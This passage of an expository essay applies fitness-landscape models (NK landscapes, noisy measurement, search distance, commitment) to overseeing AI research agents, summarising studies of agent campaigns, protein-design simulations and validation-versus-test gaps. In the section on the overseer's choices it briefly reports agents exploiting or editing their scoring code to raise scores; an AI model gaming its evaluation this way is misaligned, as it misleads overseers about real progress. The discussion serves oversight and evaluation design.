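The runs in GAMBLe were short. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed a longer campaign in which two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days. The agents designed models to detect collisions in dashcam videos. They could choose from 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 architectures, each combining a backbone (a pretrained network that extracts features from each frame), an encoder that relates frames over time, and a method of pooling the results. With three loss functions and 300 combinations of training settings, there were 108,000 discrete configurations, before counting continuous settings such as the learning rate. The agents tried 2.4% of the discrete configurations.

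In 838 experiments completed after the last bug fix, Li found that the combination of backbone and encoder explained 94% of the variance in scores, and tuning within a combination explained 6%. These percentages depend on how often the agents chose to try each combination. With equal numbers of experiments from each combination, the share explained by the choice of combination fell to 50%.

These shares show which choices matter, but they don't measure ruggedness. A choice can have a large effect and still be easy to optimize if the same option is best whatever the other settings are. That seems to be the case here, since a video backbone called V-JEPA 2 did best with every encoder. An agent could have found it by changing the backbone alone. On a second collision dataset, a different backbone did best, and the interaction between backbone and encoder explained 27% of the variance. That would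 suggest a more rugged problem, but the estimate is based on only 31 experiments.

For the 3,003 experiments after the final fix, Li fitted the curve

best score after N experiments = a − b × N^−0.11.

With this exponent, doubling the number of experiments closes only about 7% of the remaining gap to the ceiling a, and halving the gap takes about 500 times as many. The fit looks good (R² = 0.93), but curves of a running best always rise or stay level, and random reorderings of the same data gave an average R² of 0.81. Li also compared several baselines by average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a model ranks collisions above other clips:

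| Search method | Best after 50 | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, in their actual order | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Random new designs | 0.965 | 0.975 | not run |
| Agents' designs in random order | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| Agents' designs, chosen by a standard optimizer | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

The last two methods had an unfair advantage, since they could pick designs that the agents invented only after hundreds more experiments. The comparison with random new designs favours the agents, because they had already run more than 7,000 experiments and adopted V-JEPA 2 when the count started. The table is therefore weak evidence about how quickly agents search a new problem.

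Bugs can make a research problem look less rugged than it is. For part of the campaign, the code silently ignored the chosen loss function, and it used one pooling method whatever the configuration specified. A test of those choices would have shown a perfectly flat landscape. Before trusting a flat result, an overseer should check that the change took effect.

### Patterned interactions

Researchers still use the NK model to represent AI agents. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), for example, a simulated knowledge-seeking agent searches an NK landscape with 100 choices, each representing a hypothesis about the world. One objection is that real interactions have patterns. Learning rate and batch size interact for reasons that people understand and that appear in a language model's training data. The NK model assigns contributions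 at random, so an agent can't use such knowledge. *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2026) treats NK as its hardest test for this reason, and gives the language model a table of past results instead of a description of the problem.

Ghafari and colleagues offer a partial reply. They find that the number of peaks depends mostly on the strength of local interactions and on how evenly the choices share them. Dividing the interactions into separate groups raises the number slightly, while concentrating them in a few choices sharply reduces it. If only three of ten yes-or-no choices interact, even completely at random, the landscape has two peaks on average, because the other seven add none. Their basic formula also roughly matched the average number of peaks in measured biological landscapes, although these had only three to five choices.

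Given this objection, an overseer cannot infer the number of peaks from N and an average K. The overseer also needs to know whether the reversals in a sample of pairs involve many choices or keep involving the same few. If they keep involving the same few, testing all combinations of those choices may take little effort.

### Flat ground and ridges

Another objection rests on the nearly level ridges mentioned earlier. The evolutionary biologist Sergey Gavrilets gave a mathematical argument for them. Suppose each configuration has a small, independent chance of being good. Once that chance exceeds roughly one divided by the number of possible single changes, many of the good configurations join into a vast connected network. With 1,000 possible changes, about one good configuration in a thousand is enough. A search could then cross the space without descending into a valley.

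*On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (2023) found that most of the tuning landscapes it examined were smooth and nearly single-peaked, and that many changes made little difference. Some landscapes, especially for decision trees, had up to dozens of peaks. Srivastava and colleagues report that biologists have also found proteins whose landscapes are very rugged but whose high peaks are easy to reach.

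Their review also gives the modellers' reply that a search may not find a path that exists. In one family of simulated landscapes, adding more options for each choice created more uphill paths to the highest peak but made a search less likely to reach it. In a simulation of developing body shapes, 32% of searches were still going after a million steps, mostly on flat parts of the landscape. The NK model can also be harder to climb than a completely random landscape. When K stays fixed and N grows, uphill paths between distant configurations disappear, because some two-way reversals persist whatever the other settings are.

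Flat regions of a landscape help only a search that can accept changes that leave the score the same. Karpathy's agent keeps only improvements, so it can move along a flat region only when chance variation makes a neutral change look like an improvement. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) measures flatness as the longest stretch of unchanged scores in a random walk, divided by the walk's length. An overseer can calculate this from the same walk used for the correlation, treating score differences within the normal variation between repeated runs as no change.

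### Edits that carry meaning

The NK model measures distance by counting the switches that differ. Counting changed lines of code would be a poor measure of how much a program's ideas or behaviour have changed, since one idea may take fifty lines and changing one character can break a program. *ELMER* (2026) trained a model to make small, medium or large changes on request, and defined size by how much the program's actions changed. This improved the search compared with several alternatives, including editing the program's structure directly.

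Moves by language models may also be hard to reverse. In the NK model, any step from one configuration to a neighbour can also be taken in the other direction. Song (2025), in *Where to Search*, mapped 34,651 steps by an agent looking for a formula to fit a dataset. Only about 2% of formulas belonged to a loop of moves that the agent made regularly. This figure may be low partly because Song excluded rare moves and the system kept only updates that passed a scoring filter.

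One reply is to redefine a program's neighbours as whatever the model generates from it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, did this for six tasks and described the landscapes as rugged, with many peaks. But on the travelling salesman problem, programs had only two to five recorded neighbours on average. Even if scores were random, roughly a sixth to a third of such programs would beat all their neighbours, so some of the apparent peaks are probably due to sparse sampling. Ellis and Castro's effective landscape is a more general version of this reply, and it implies that an overseer who changes the model should measure ruggedness again.

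Agents still search locally, even though they can make meaningful edits. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that the models that worked best in evolutionary search were good at refining solutions locally. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), three language models searched greedily and covered little of the space. They did well on functions with many good local solutions, but when the best solution was isolated, all three did worse than CMA-ES, a standard optimization algorithm.

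### Which NK results carry over

The theorem about two-way reversals applies to any landscape of separate choices without ties, whether its interactions are random or patterned. If there are ties, the theorem needs a modified form in which one of the "changes" may be a combination of several. The theorem is less useful when an agent rewrites everything at once, because such an edit cannot always be split into two changes that can be tested separately.

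Levinthal found that the starting point affects the final form. This should also hold on any landscape with several peaks, and the clusters in GAMBLe are consistent with it. A language model's starting point includes the history in its prompt, so two runs that start from identical code can still diverge if their histories differ.

The NK model's numbers do not transfer to real research problems. Its peak counts, its climb lengths and the fall of peak heights towards the average all depend on random contributions and single-switch moves. Kauffman and Levin's rule that the wait for an improvement doubles after each success assumes that a long jump lands on a value unrelated to the current one. An agent that knows the literature should often find improvements faster than this on a familiar problem, but the rule may be more accurate for a problem unlike anything in the agent's training data.

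## Setting a score when measurements are noisy or incomplete

A research agent climbs the landscape of measured scores, which usually only approximate what the overseer wants, such as a model that will work well on next year's data after a full training run. A measured score that the agent improves in place of the true goal is called a proxy score. It can differ from the goal randomly, because the same design scores differently each time it is tested, or systematically, because the test leaves something out.

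### Peaks in the wrong place

In the earlier three-choice landscape, 111 has the highest value, 0.80, and 100 is a lower peak at 0.60. Suppose a flaw in the test adds 0.30 to any configuration whose first choice is 1 and whose third is 0. Configuration 100 then scores 0.90 and 110 scores 0.85. An agent that starts at 111 will move to 110 and then to 100, and the true value of its configuration will fall from 0.80 to 0.60 while the measured score rises.

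The flaw also leaves only one measured peak, so every uphill search ends at 100. The measured landscape is smoother than the true one, so low ruggedness is not evidence of a good score. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because the flaw adds the same 0.30 every time.

Karpathy's five-minute training limit could favor the wrong designs if the overseer wants a model that trains for days, because some changes speed up early learning but do harm later. An overseer can check by training perhaps ten designs, from poor to good, at full length and seeing whether they rank in the same order as on the short test. If the order changes among the best designs, raising the short-test score further may achieve little.

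### The best of many noisy readings

Because the agent picks the highest reading, random errors tend to inflate the winner's score even when they average zero. Suppose it tests 50 equally good designs, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The largest of the 50 errors averages about 2.25 points, so the log will appear to contain an improvement of that size even though no design is better than any other. If the agent averages four readings of each design, the typical error falls to half a point, and the winner's score is too high by about 1.12 points.

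That takes 200 experiments. If the budget stays at about 50, the agent can test only 12 designs four times each, and whether it should do so depends on how much the designs really differ. The table gives the average true value of the winner, in points above the average design, when true values follow a bell curve:

| Standard deviation of true values | 50 designs, one reading each | 12 designs, four readings each |
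|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.59 | 1.46 |
| 0.25 points | 0.14 | 0.18 |

In this comparison, repeating a measurement is worthwhile only when the spread of true values is less than about three quarters of the noise. *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments* examined the same trade-off for simulated evolution and found that less accurate evaluation sometimes makes the search more efficient.

An unbiased estimate of the winner's quality requires far fewer readings than measuring every candidate four times. One more reading of the winner is enough, because the new reading played no part in the selection and so has an average error of zero.

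A lucky reading can also block later progress if the agent stores it and compares new designs with it. Suppose the stored reading is 2.25 points too high. A new design that is truly one point better will score higher than it only 11% of the time. If the agent measured both designs afresh, the better one would score higher 76% of the time. *Heuristics for Sampling Repetitions in Noisy Landscapes with Fitness Caching* (Stonedahl and Stonedahl) studies how storing readings interacts with averaging repeated ones. Karpathy's loop has no step for measuring the current best again, so a lucky result stays until a new design scores higher.

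### Noisy climbs on NK landscapes

In *Adaptive Walks with Noisy Fitness Measurements*, Levitan and Kauffman (1995) simulated hill climbing on NK landscapes with random errors in the measured values. An error can make the search reject a better configuration or accept a worse one. When the noise was the same everywhere, increasing it could make the searches leave the peaks ("melt") and wander over larger regions. But a small amount of noise gave better results than none.

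The three-choice landscape suggests why. A search without noise stays at 100, a poor peak whose best neighbour, 110, is only 0.05 lower. If each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the search remeasures both configurations for each comparison, 110 will look better about 24% of the time. From there the search can easily reach 111, the good peak. It will usually stay there, because the best neighbour of 111 is 0.22 lower and will look better only about once in a thousand comparisons. If the standard deviation is 0.30, that neighbour looks better 30% of the time, and the search can't stay at 111.

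An agent that stores its readings benefits less from this, because one lucky reading of 100 makes that peak harder to leave. Even when noise improves the search path, the overseer still has to deal with it when choosing and reporting the final design.

Levitan and Kauffman also tried noise that shrinks quickly as fitness rises. With this noise, searches typically wandered until they found a fairly good configuration, then climbed to the nearest peak. A search over research code may behave similarly if half-working designs give erratic results and good ones give stable results, but an overseer would need to check this by running designs of both kinds repeatedly.

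### Early bad luck

Selecting designs on noisy scores leads an agent to overrate the ones it keeps and underrate the ones it drops. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the underrating the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too.

Suppose an agent knows its usual optimizer's score precisely, and a new optimizer is actually half a point better. If readings have a standard deviation of one point, the first reading of the new optimizer will fall below the usual score 31% of the time. If the agent then drops the new optimizer, it will take no more readings that could correct the mistake. If the first reading is too high, the agent keeps using the new optimizer, and later readings bring the estimate down. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell describes this mechanism,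 in which the learner corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates, and extends the argument to learners that merely sample a disappointing option less often.

The effect is stronger for options with variable results. If the new optimizer's readings vary twice as much, the chance of a discouraging start rises from 31% to 40%. Denrell and March offered this as another explanation for behaviour usually attributed to risk aversion or resistance to change. A research agent's log may likewise show it avoiding unfamiliar methods even if nothing in the model disposes it against them. I infer this from a theory of learning in people and organizations, but the argument applies to any learner that repeats what worked and abandons what didn't. If the agent took four readings before deciding, it would wrongly drop the optimizer in the first example 16% of the time.

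### Five language models and sixty measurements

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested how language models divide a budget between measuring new candidates and repeating earlier measurements. Its simulation, Wellocate, imitates a laboratory campaign to improve a protein. Each candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, so there are 160,000 possible candidates.

Karim and Keon used three landscapes. One, the grid, is an NK landscape with N = 4 and K = 1, in which each letter's contribution also depends on the next letter. The other two come from published measurements of the proteins GB1 and PhoQ. Karim and Keon scrambled the names of the amino acids in the protein data so that a model couldn't answer from memory. When they left the real amino acid names in the GB1 data, Claude Opus 4.7 named the best measured variant in the first round in 11 of 20 campaigns.

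A campaign goes like this:

1. The agent starts with one working candidate and its true value. On the grid that value is 6.87, and the best possible is 8.76.
2. In each of 15 rounds, the agent orders four measurements, which can be of new candidates or old ones. That makes 60 in all.
3. The simulation rejects candidates outside the top 7% of the landscape, which stand for proteins that don't work. The agent can try up to three replacements before it loses the slot.
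4. About 15% of the remaining orders fail at random. The others return the true value plus an error with a standard deviation of 7.3% of that value.
5. After the last round the agent nominates one candidate, and its true value is the agent's result.

Near the top of the grid, the typical error is about 0.6, or a third of the distance from the starting value to the best value.

Five models took part without tools, and each received only the task and the history of its orders and readings. For comparison, Karim and Keon wrote three simple programs. The guessing rule re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and uses the other slots for candidates that differ from it by one letter. The informed rule does the same but also uses information about which candidates work. The model-guided rule estimates how much each letter adds at each position and orders the candidates with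 the highest predicted values. It re-tests one leading candidate in most rounds and its best four candidates in each of the last three rounds.

The results on the grid include two kinds of loss. Exploration loss is the distance from the best candidate on the landscape to the best one the agent measured. Selection loss is the distance from that measured candidate to the one the agent nominated.

| | Slots spent re-testing | True value of final pick | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
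|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

All five models picked worse candidates than the guessing rule. The model-guided rule reached 7.93 and the informed rule 8.00. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 chose well among the candidates they had measured, but had measured few good ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the guessing rule but often chose the wrong candidate. In 78% of its campaigns, its final pick had been measured only once, compared with 2% for the guessing rule.

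The comparison somewhat favours the guessing rule, because Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests after seeing which setting did best. With no re-tests, its picks averaged 7.71, about the same as the models' picks. The models still failed to find a better division of the budget, but a lab using an untuned rule might have done no better than the models.

On the two proteins, the differences were much larger on GB1 than on PhoQ:

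| | GB1: re-testing | GB1: final pick | PhoQ: re-testing | PhoQ: final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 1.12 | 64% | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.83 |
| Opus 4.7 | 63% | 4.78 | 63% | 1.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 6.36 | 24% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 4.90 | 15% | 1.72 |
| Guessing rule | 1% | 6.09 | 1% | 2.05 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over the guessing rule is uncertain on both proteins, partly because it nominated the same candidate in many of its campaigns.

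The guessing rule did best with one re-test per round on the grid and none on the proteins. On the grid, the scores of the ten best candidates fall within a range of about a third of the noise's standard deviation, so a single reading can hardly tell them apart. The ten best span nearly three standard deviations on GB1 and nearly seven on PhoQ. Re-testing began to help on PhoQ only when the noise was about four times as high, and on GB1 when it was about eight times as high. An overseer therefore can't rely on one share of re-tests being right for every problem.

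### Why the models repeated themselves

Uncertainty about the readings explains only part of the re-testing. When Karim and Keon removed the noise without telling the models, the three models that re-tested heavily still used between half and nearly all of their slots on repeats. In a separate one-round test, they told the models that the readings were exact, and repeats still took up 24% to 56% of the round.

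Karim and Keon then tried three kinds of help on the grid. A running summary of each candidate's readings and a description of the landscape each changed re-testing by at most five percentage points. A list of ten untried candidates reduced re-testing by 18 points for Opus 4.7, 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31 for DeepSeek V3.1. They conclude that these models repeat measurements because the models run short of new candidates worth trying.

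The list helped most on GB1. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Flash tested an average of 3.9 different candidates per campaign and DeepSeek V3.1 tested 2.4. The list raised the true values of their final picks by more than three units. On the grid, both measured better candidates when they had the list, but all three heavy re-testers became worse at choosing among the candidates they had measured. A simple model fitted to the agent's own readings ranked the list, so some of the benefit may have come from the ranking.

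Gemini 3.1 Pro had enough candidates, and the list barely changed its behaviour. Karim and Keon replayed its grid campaigns but used the last round to re-test its top three candidates. This recovered about 23% of its selection loss, and using the last two rounds recovered about 27%. By then the agent had dozens of candidates with one reading each, so a few more readings could check only some of them. Karim and Keon suggest re-testing throughout a campaign but didn't try this with the model itself.

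Their trained program complicates that advice. They used reinforcement learning to train a small network on other NK landscapes. On the models' grid campaigns, its picks averaged about 7.87, better than all five models'. It used about 10% of its slots for re-tests, less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in tests on new grid landscapes most of its re-tests were second attempts at failed orders. So an agent can re-test very little and still choose well if it is good at deciding what to measure.

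Agents with tools might behave differently. An agent that can run code could keep its own averages or fit a model to its readings, much as the model-guided rule does. Repeat measurements could also be more useful in real laboratories than in the simulation, because making a new variant costs more than remeasuring an old one, and repeats can reveal drift in the equipment.

### Validation scores and test scores

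Machine-learning agents usually compare designs on a validation set, which is data kept out of training. If the set has 1,000 examples and a model gets about 90% right, the random choice of examples gives its measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. Retesting the model on the same examples doesn't reduce that error. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) points out that after many rounds of feedback from one validation set, the gap between measured and true loss can in principle be large, and examines what keeps it small in ordinary machine-learning research.

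Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how the gap between validation and test scores affects agents on MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 tasks from the data-science competition site Kaggle. The agents had 24 hours per task and could see validation scores but not test scores. The validation score of a greedy agent called AIDE kept improving, while its test performance levelled off and fell slightly.

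To find out where the loss arose, Toledo and colleagues gave four agents access to the test scores. The share of attempts that won a medal rose by 9.4 to 16.6 percentage points when the agents used these scores for both the search and the final choice, and by 9 to 13 points when they searched by validation score and used the test scores only for the final choice. The final choice accounted for the whole gap for the two agents with less greedy search methods, and for more than 60% of it for the two greedy agents. Most of the loss was what Wellocate calls selection loss, because the agents' records already contained better designs than the ones they chose.

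These gains are an upper limit, because choosing the highest test score also favours designs that got lucky on the test set, and the same test set decides the medals. A less drastic measure, counting the best of the three designs with the highest validation scores, still recovered much of the loss.

Toledo and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting, meaning the agents had tuned their designs to the validation examples. In *AIRA2*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation. They reproduced the decline with agents that split the data themselves and reported their own scores. They then used a single fixed split, with 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for the score that guides the search and 10% for the final choice. They hid the answers in the last two parts from the agent and calculated the scores outside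 its working environment.

With these rules, performance kept improving for 72 hours. The reported gain was 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, although the averages in the results table give slightly larger gains. Choosing the final design by its score on the separate 10% of the data, rather than by its search score, made little difference. This choice should have mattered more if the agents had been tuning their designs to the search examples.

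Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore blame inconsistent evaluation for the earlier decline. Some designs got an easy split of the data, and in one case a bug gave perfect validation scores on every split, which ruined the rest of the search. Because they introduced the fixed split, hidden answers and outside scoring together, we can't tell how much each contributed. They also warn that overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute.

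### The overseer's choices

The first decision is who may change the score. An agent that can edit the scoring code may find that changing the test is the easiest way to raise its score, and agents in a study of weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, did find exploits in their scoring. Calculating the score where the agent can't reach it, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues do, is safer than telling the agent not to edit the scoring file, as Karpathy does. But this also prevents the agent from fixing mistakes in the scoring, so the agent should be able to report a suspected fault. A person should also investigate any score that seems too good.

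Sometimes the score has to change, as the proxy did during a campaign to build a model of cells. Old and new scores then can't be compared, because the agent is in effect searching a different landscape. Before the search resumes, the overseer should rescore the current best design and several earlier alternatives, since one that the agent had dropped may do better under the new score.

Held-out data, which the agent never sees, are most useful for the final choice. An overseer could take the three designs with the highest search scores and compare them on data not used in the search. If the three are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's score will still be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations, so a figure meant for publication needs more unseen data or a new experiment. Held-out scores lose their value if the overseer gives them to the agent after every run,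 because they then become part of the search.

It makes sense to repeat the measurements that will guide later work first. In Karpathy's longer trial, the agent kept about 20 of 700 changes. Running each kept change three more times would have added about 60 experiments, or 9%, and would have caught many of the changes that only looked like improvements. These repeats would not recover a good idea that had an unlucky first measurement, so the overseer may want to reserve some experiments for retrying ideas that narrowly failed. If the log shows that the agent keeps measuring the same few designs, it probably needs new candidates rather than more repeats.

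Repeating a measurement reduces only the errors that vary between repeats. Training the same design again with different random numbers helps average out luck in training, but not luck in the choice of validation examples. To reduce the second kind of luck, the overseer needs more examples or different ones.

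## Deciding how far to search and how long to persist

Once the problem and score are set, an overseer must decide how much each experiment may change the design and how many poor results the agent should accept before abandoning an idea. Both decisions depend on how good the current design is.

### Distance and the current position

Kauffman, Lobo and Macready (2000), in *Optimal search on a technology landscape*, asked how a firm's present technology affects where it should look for a better one. They treated a technology as a list of operations, each with a few possible settings, and measured the distance between two technologies by the number of settings that differ. Their patent application on the same model, *Method for optimal search on a technology landscape* (2001), describes simulations with 100 operations that each had two settings. From starting values near 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70,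 they sampled 5,000 configurations at every distance from 1 to 100 and compared the expected best result of six trials at each distance.

From an average start on a landscape with few interactions, changing about 50 settings gave the best results. Changing more didn't help, partly because only one configuration differs from the start in all 100 settings, so very long jumps offer little variety. At an interaction level of 5 (the equivalent of K), the best distance from an average start fell to about five changes, and at 11 it was shorter still. Firms that started at 0.70 did best searching their immediate neighbourhood, while firms that started at 0.35 did best searching far away.

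Two opposing effects explain the pattern. Configurations far from a good design tend to be closer to average, and therefore worse. But they also vary more, which raises the best of several trials. If values follow a bell curve, the expected value of the best of six trials is about

ρx + 1.27 √(1 − ρ²).

Here x is the current value, in standard deviations above the average configuration, and ρ is the correlation between configurations at the chosen distance. The number 1.27 is the average of the highest of six draws from a standard bell curve. On an NK landscape with 30 choices and K = 2, the correlation is 0.90 after one change, 0.72 after three and 0.28 after ten. The table shows how far the best of six trials should exceed the current design, in standard deviations:

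| Current design | One change | Three changes | Ten changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below average | 0.65 | 1.16 | 1.94 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.22 |
| 1 above average | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 above average | 0.35 | 0.32 | −0.22 |
| 3 above average | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.94 |

A negative number means that even the best of the six will probably be worse than the current design. As the design improves, the best distance falls from ten changes to one.

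Most research agents start from working code, which is far better than a random configuration, so this rule would favour small changes from the beginning. But an agent's long jumps aren't random either, so it is more useful to compare the current score with the scores of the agent's recent long jumps. If half of them come close to the current best, the agent should probably keep making them.

In the model of Kauffman and colleagues, the cost of a trial also rises in proportion to its distance, meaning the number of changes it makes. The firm works out a reservation price for each distance, which is the current value at which a trial at that distance is no longer worth its cost. It searches at the distance with the highest reservation price, and stops when its current value exceeds all of them. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that a rule of this kind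 remains optimal for many searchers who learn about their options as they go. In Karpathy's setup every experiment takes the same time, but a large change often needs several experiments before the agent can judge it fairly.

### How long blind jumps take to succeed

Suppose an agent makes jumps so long that every score is independent of the others. After t jumps, the chance that the next one sets a new best is

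1/(t + 1),

because each of the t + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. This holds for any distribution of scores, provided the distribution stays the same and there are no ties.

By the same reasoning, after t jumps, the chance that the next m all fail to find a new best is t/(t + m). To have an even chance of finding one, the agent must make as many more jumps as it has already made. At a constant rate, that takes another hour after one hour of searching and another eight hours after eight.

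The expected number of new bests in t jumps, counting the first, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which is 5.2 after 100 jumps and 7.5 after 1,000. Kauffman and Levin's doubling rule gave about ten after 1,000, which is somewhat too high because the rule halves the chance of another success after each one. Each success in fact multiplies that chance by a random fraction between 0 and 1. The fraction averages one half, but a product of several such fractions usually shrinks faster than repeated halving, typically to 0.37 of its previous value with each success.

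In Karpathy's longer trial, the agent ran 700 experiments and kept about 20 improvements. If the starting code and all the experiments had been independent draws, it would have found about six. Its search was therefore better than blind, even though it began with good code. Noise alone would also produce about six apparent improvements in 700 measurements of an unchanged design, so a short list of accepted changes is weak evidence of progress.

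### Using a simple model to choose a region

Distant search is much cheaper for someone who knows roughly where to look. Gavetti and Levinthal (2000), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, simulated firms with a simplified picture of their landscape:

1. The picture includes only some of the N choices.
2. Each combination of those choices has an estimated value, which is the average of all the real configurations that contain it.
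3. The firm adopts the combination with the highest estimate, even if this means changing several choices at once.
4. It then tries real changes one at a time and keeps the improvements.

The three-choice landscape from the account of the NK model shows how this can help. Local search from 000 stops at 100, which has a value of 0.60. Suppose a firm at 000 has a picture of only the second and third choices, so it sees the average value for each combination of those two. The average is 0.69 when both are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the firm moves to 011. The value there is only 0.58, but one more change takes the firm to the highest peak, 111, at 0.80. A firm whose picture includes only the first choice sees an average of 0.48 when that choice is 0 and 0.61 when it is 1, so it moves to 100 and gets stuck.

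Gavetti and Levinthal found that such pictures, although crude, were a powerful guide to the initial search, and that experience then supplied the details. *Strategy Making in Novel and Complex Worlds* (Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin, 2005) studied a related method, analogy. In a passage that Farjoun (2008) quotes, managers in a new setting recall the broad policies that worked in similar settings and begin a local search from those policies.

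Similarly, a language model asked to improve an image classifier can begin with a recipe that has worked for many other classifiers, without testing the thousands of alternatives. Prior knowledge also helped Claude Opus 4.7 in Karim and Keon's protein simulation when it could see the real amino acid names.

But the simulated firms' estimates in Gavetti and Levinthal's model are correct averages, as *The Value of Moderate Obsession* (Winter, Cattani and Dorsch, 2007) points out. A language model lacks this advantage. Its knowledge comes largely from what people have written, and people write more about popular methods and successful experiments, so its estimate for an unusual region may be badly wrong.

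People can also improve their model of a problem while they search. In a laboratory experiment, *Searching far away from the lamp-post* found that as people learned about a problem's structure, they began to make "model-based" moves in addition to local steps and random distant ones. Most research agents can't change their underlying language model during a run, so anything they learn has to go into their notes or the history in their prompt.

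An overseer can test the agent's knowledge by asking it to predict the score before each distant experiment. If its predictions rank ten such experiments roughly in the right order, its long jumps are much better than random ones. If the predictions are no better than chance, the waiting times in the previous section are a reasonable guide.

### Commitment to a direction

Even a good idea about where to look is useless if the agent abandons it after the first bad score. Winter and colleagues simulated this problem on a landscape that looks like real terrain, with 64 × 64 points and a highest point of about 100. Each firm has a preferred direction, which could represent knowledge, a guess or an obsession. At every step the firm compares the eight neighbouring points and moves to the one with the highest score on this formula:

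(1 − v) × (gain in value / 3.125) + v × (1 − angle/90).

The angle is the number of degrees between the move and the preferred direction, so the last bracket is 1 for a move straight ahead and −1 for a move straight back. A firm with v = 0 only climbs, and a firm with v = 1 ignores value. If staying put counts as zero, a firm will accept a loss in value of up to 3.125 × v/(1 − v) to move straight ahead. That is 0.8 points at v = 0.2, 3.1 points at v = 0.5 and 12.5 points at v = 0.8.

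Firms started on flat ground with a value of zero, where only the preferred direction could guide them. Winter and colleagues ran 500 firms on each of 100 landscapes, long enough for about 100 searches per firm. These are the average final values for firms with similar preferred directions:

| Landscape | v = 0.2 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rugged | 64 | 87 | 21 |
| Smooth | 96 | 94 | 9 |
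| Rugged, rising roughly in the preferred direction | 81 | 92 | 82 |
| Smooth, rising roughly in the preferred direction | 101 | 94 | 86 |

On rugged landscapes, moderate commitment to a preferred direction did best, even when that direction was good. Firms with little commitment stopped on low peaks, while those with too much continued past high ground and back down. On smooth landscapes, low commitment did slightly better.

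The advantage depends on the shape of the terrain. In these landscapes, higher peaks tend to be steeper, so a moderately committed firm can leave a low hill but stays on a high peak because the drop around it is too large. If the best design sits on a broad, gentle hill, the same firm will drift away from it. Nobody has shown that the high peaks in research problems are steep, so an overseer cannot simply copy the v = 0.5 setting.

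High commitment is also less dangerous for research agents than for these firms. The table gives each firm's final value, and highly committed firms had often found better positions earlier. Karpathy's agent saves each accepted design, so it could return to its best one after an unsuccessful search. Too much persistence would then waste experiments but not lose the best result.

### Targets and tolerated losses

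In another tradition of organization theory, search depends on a target, or aspiration level. An organization searches for something better when it falls short of its target and stops once it meets it. *Determinants of Firms' Backward- and Forward-Looking R&D Search Behavior* found a version of this among US manufacturers between 1980 and 2001. Firms below their target searched even more when they seemed unlikely to reach it the following year, and less when they expected to recover. The finding doesn't show whether this behavior improves firms' results.

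*Signposts for Problemistic Search* (Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo, 2025) simulates agents searching NK landscapes. Each agent has an aspiration level and a survival point, which is the lowest performance it will accept. Both are set as ranks in the population. With an aspiration level of 0.75 and a survival point of 0.25, an agent is satisfied in the top quarter and refuses any move that would put it in the bottom quarter. An unsatisfied agent looks at all neighbouring positions. If any would satisfy it, the agent picks one of those at random. Otherwise it picks at random among the acceptable ones, even if they are worse than its present position.

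The rule lets an agent cross a valley. In the three-choice landscape, now with fixed thresholds instead of ranks, suppose an agent at 100 (0.60) has a target of at least 0.70. If it rejects anything below 0.58, it stays at 100. If it accepts anything from 0.52 up, its only move is to 110 (0.55), and from there it reaches 111 (0.80). If it accepts anything from 0.45 up, it may take the same route, but it may also go back to 000 first. Accepting lower values makes the agent less likely to get trapped but slows the search.

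Zeijen and colleagues found the same trade-off in populations of 100 agents. The aspiration level mattered most in the short run and the survival point in the long run. When all agents had the same very low survival point and an aspiration of about 0.4 or more, the whole population eventually reached the highest peak. Their targets were modest, but each agent's success raised the standard for the others.

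The results changed when agents with different thresholds competed and poor performers risked elimination. Those with an aspiration of 0.75 and a survival point of 0.25 survived best. Very tolerant agents were often eliminated before they found a good peak. They won in the end only when competition was weak, with one of 90 agents replaced per period instead of five.

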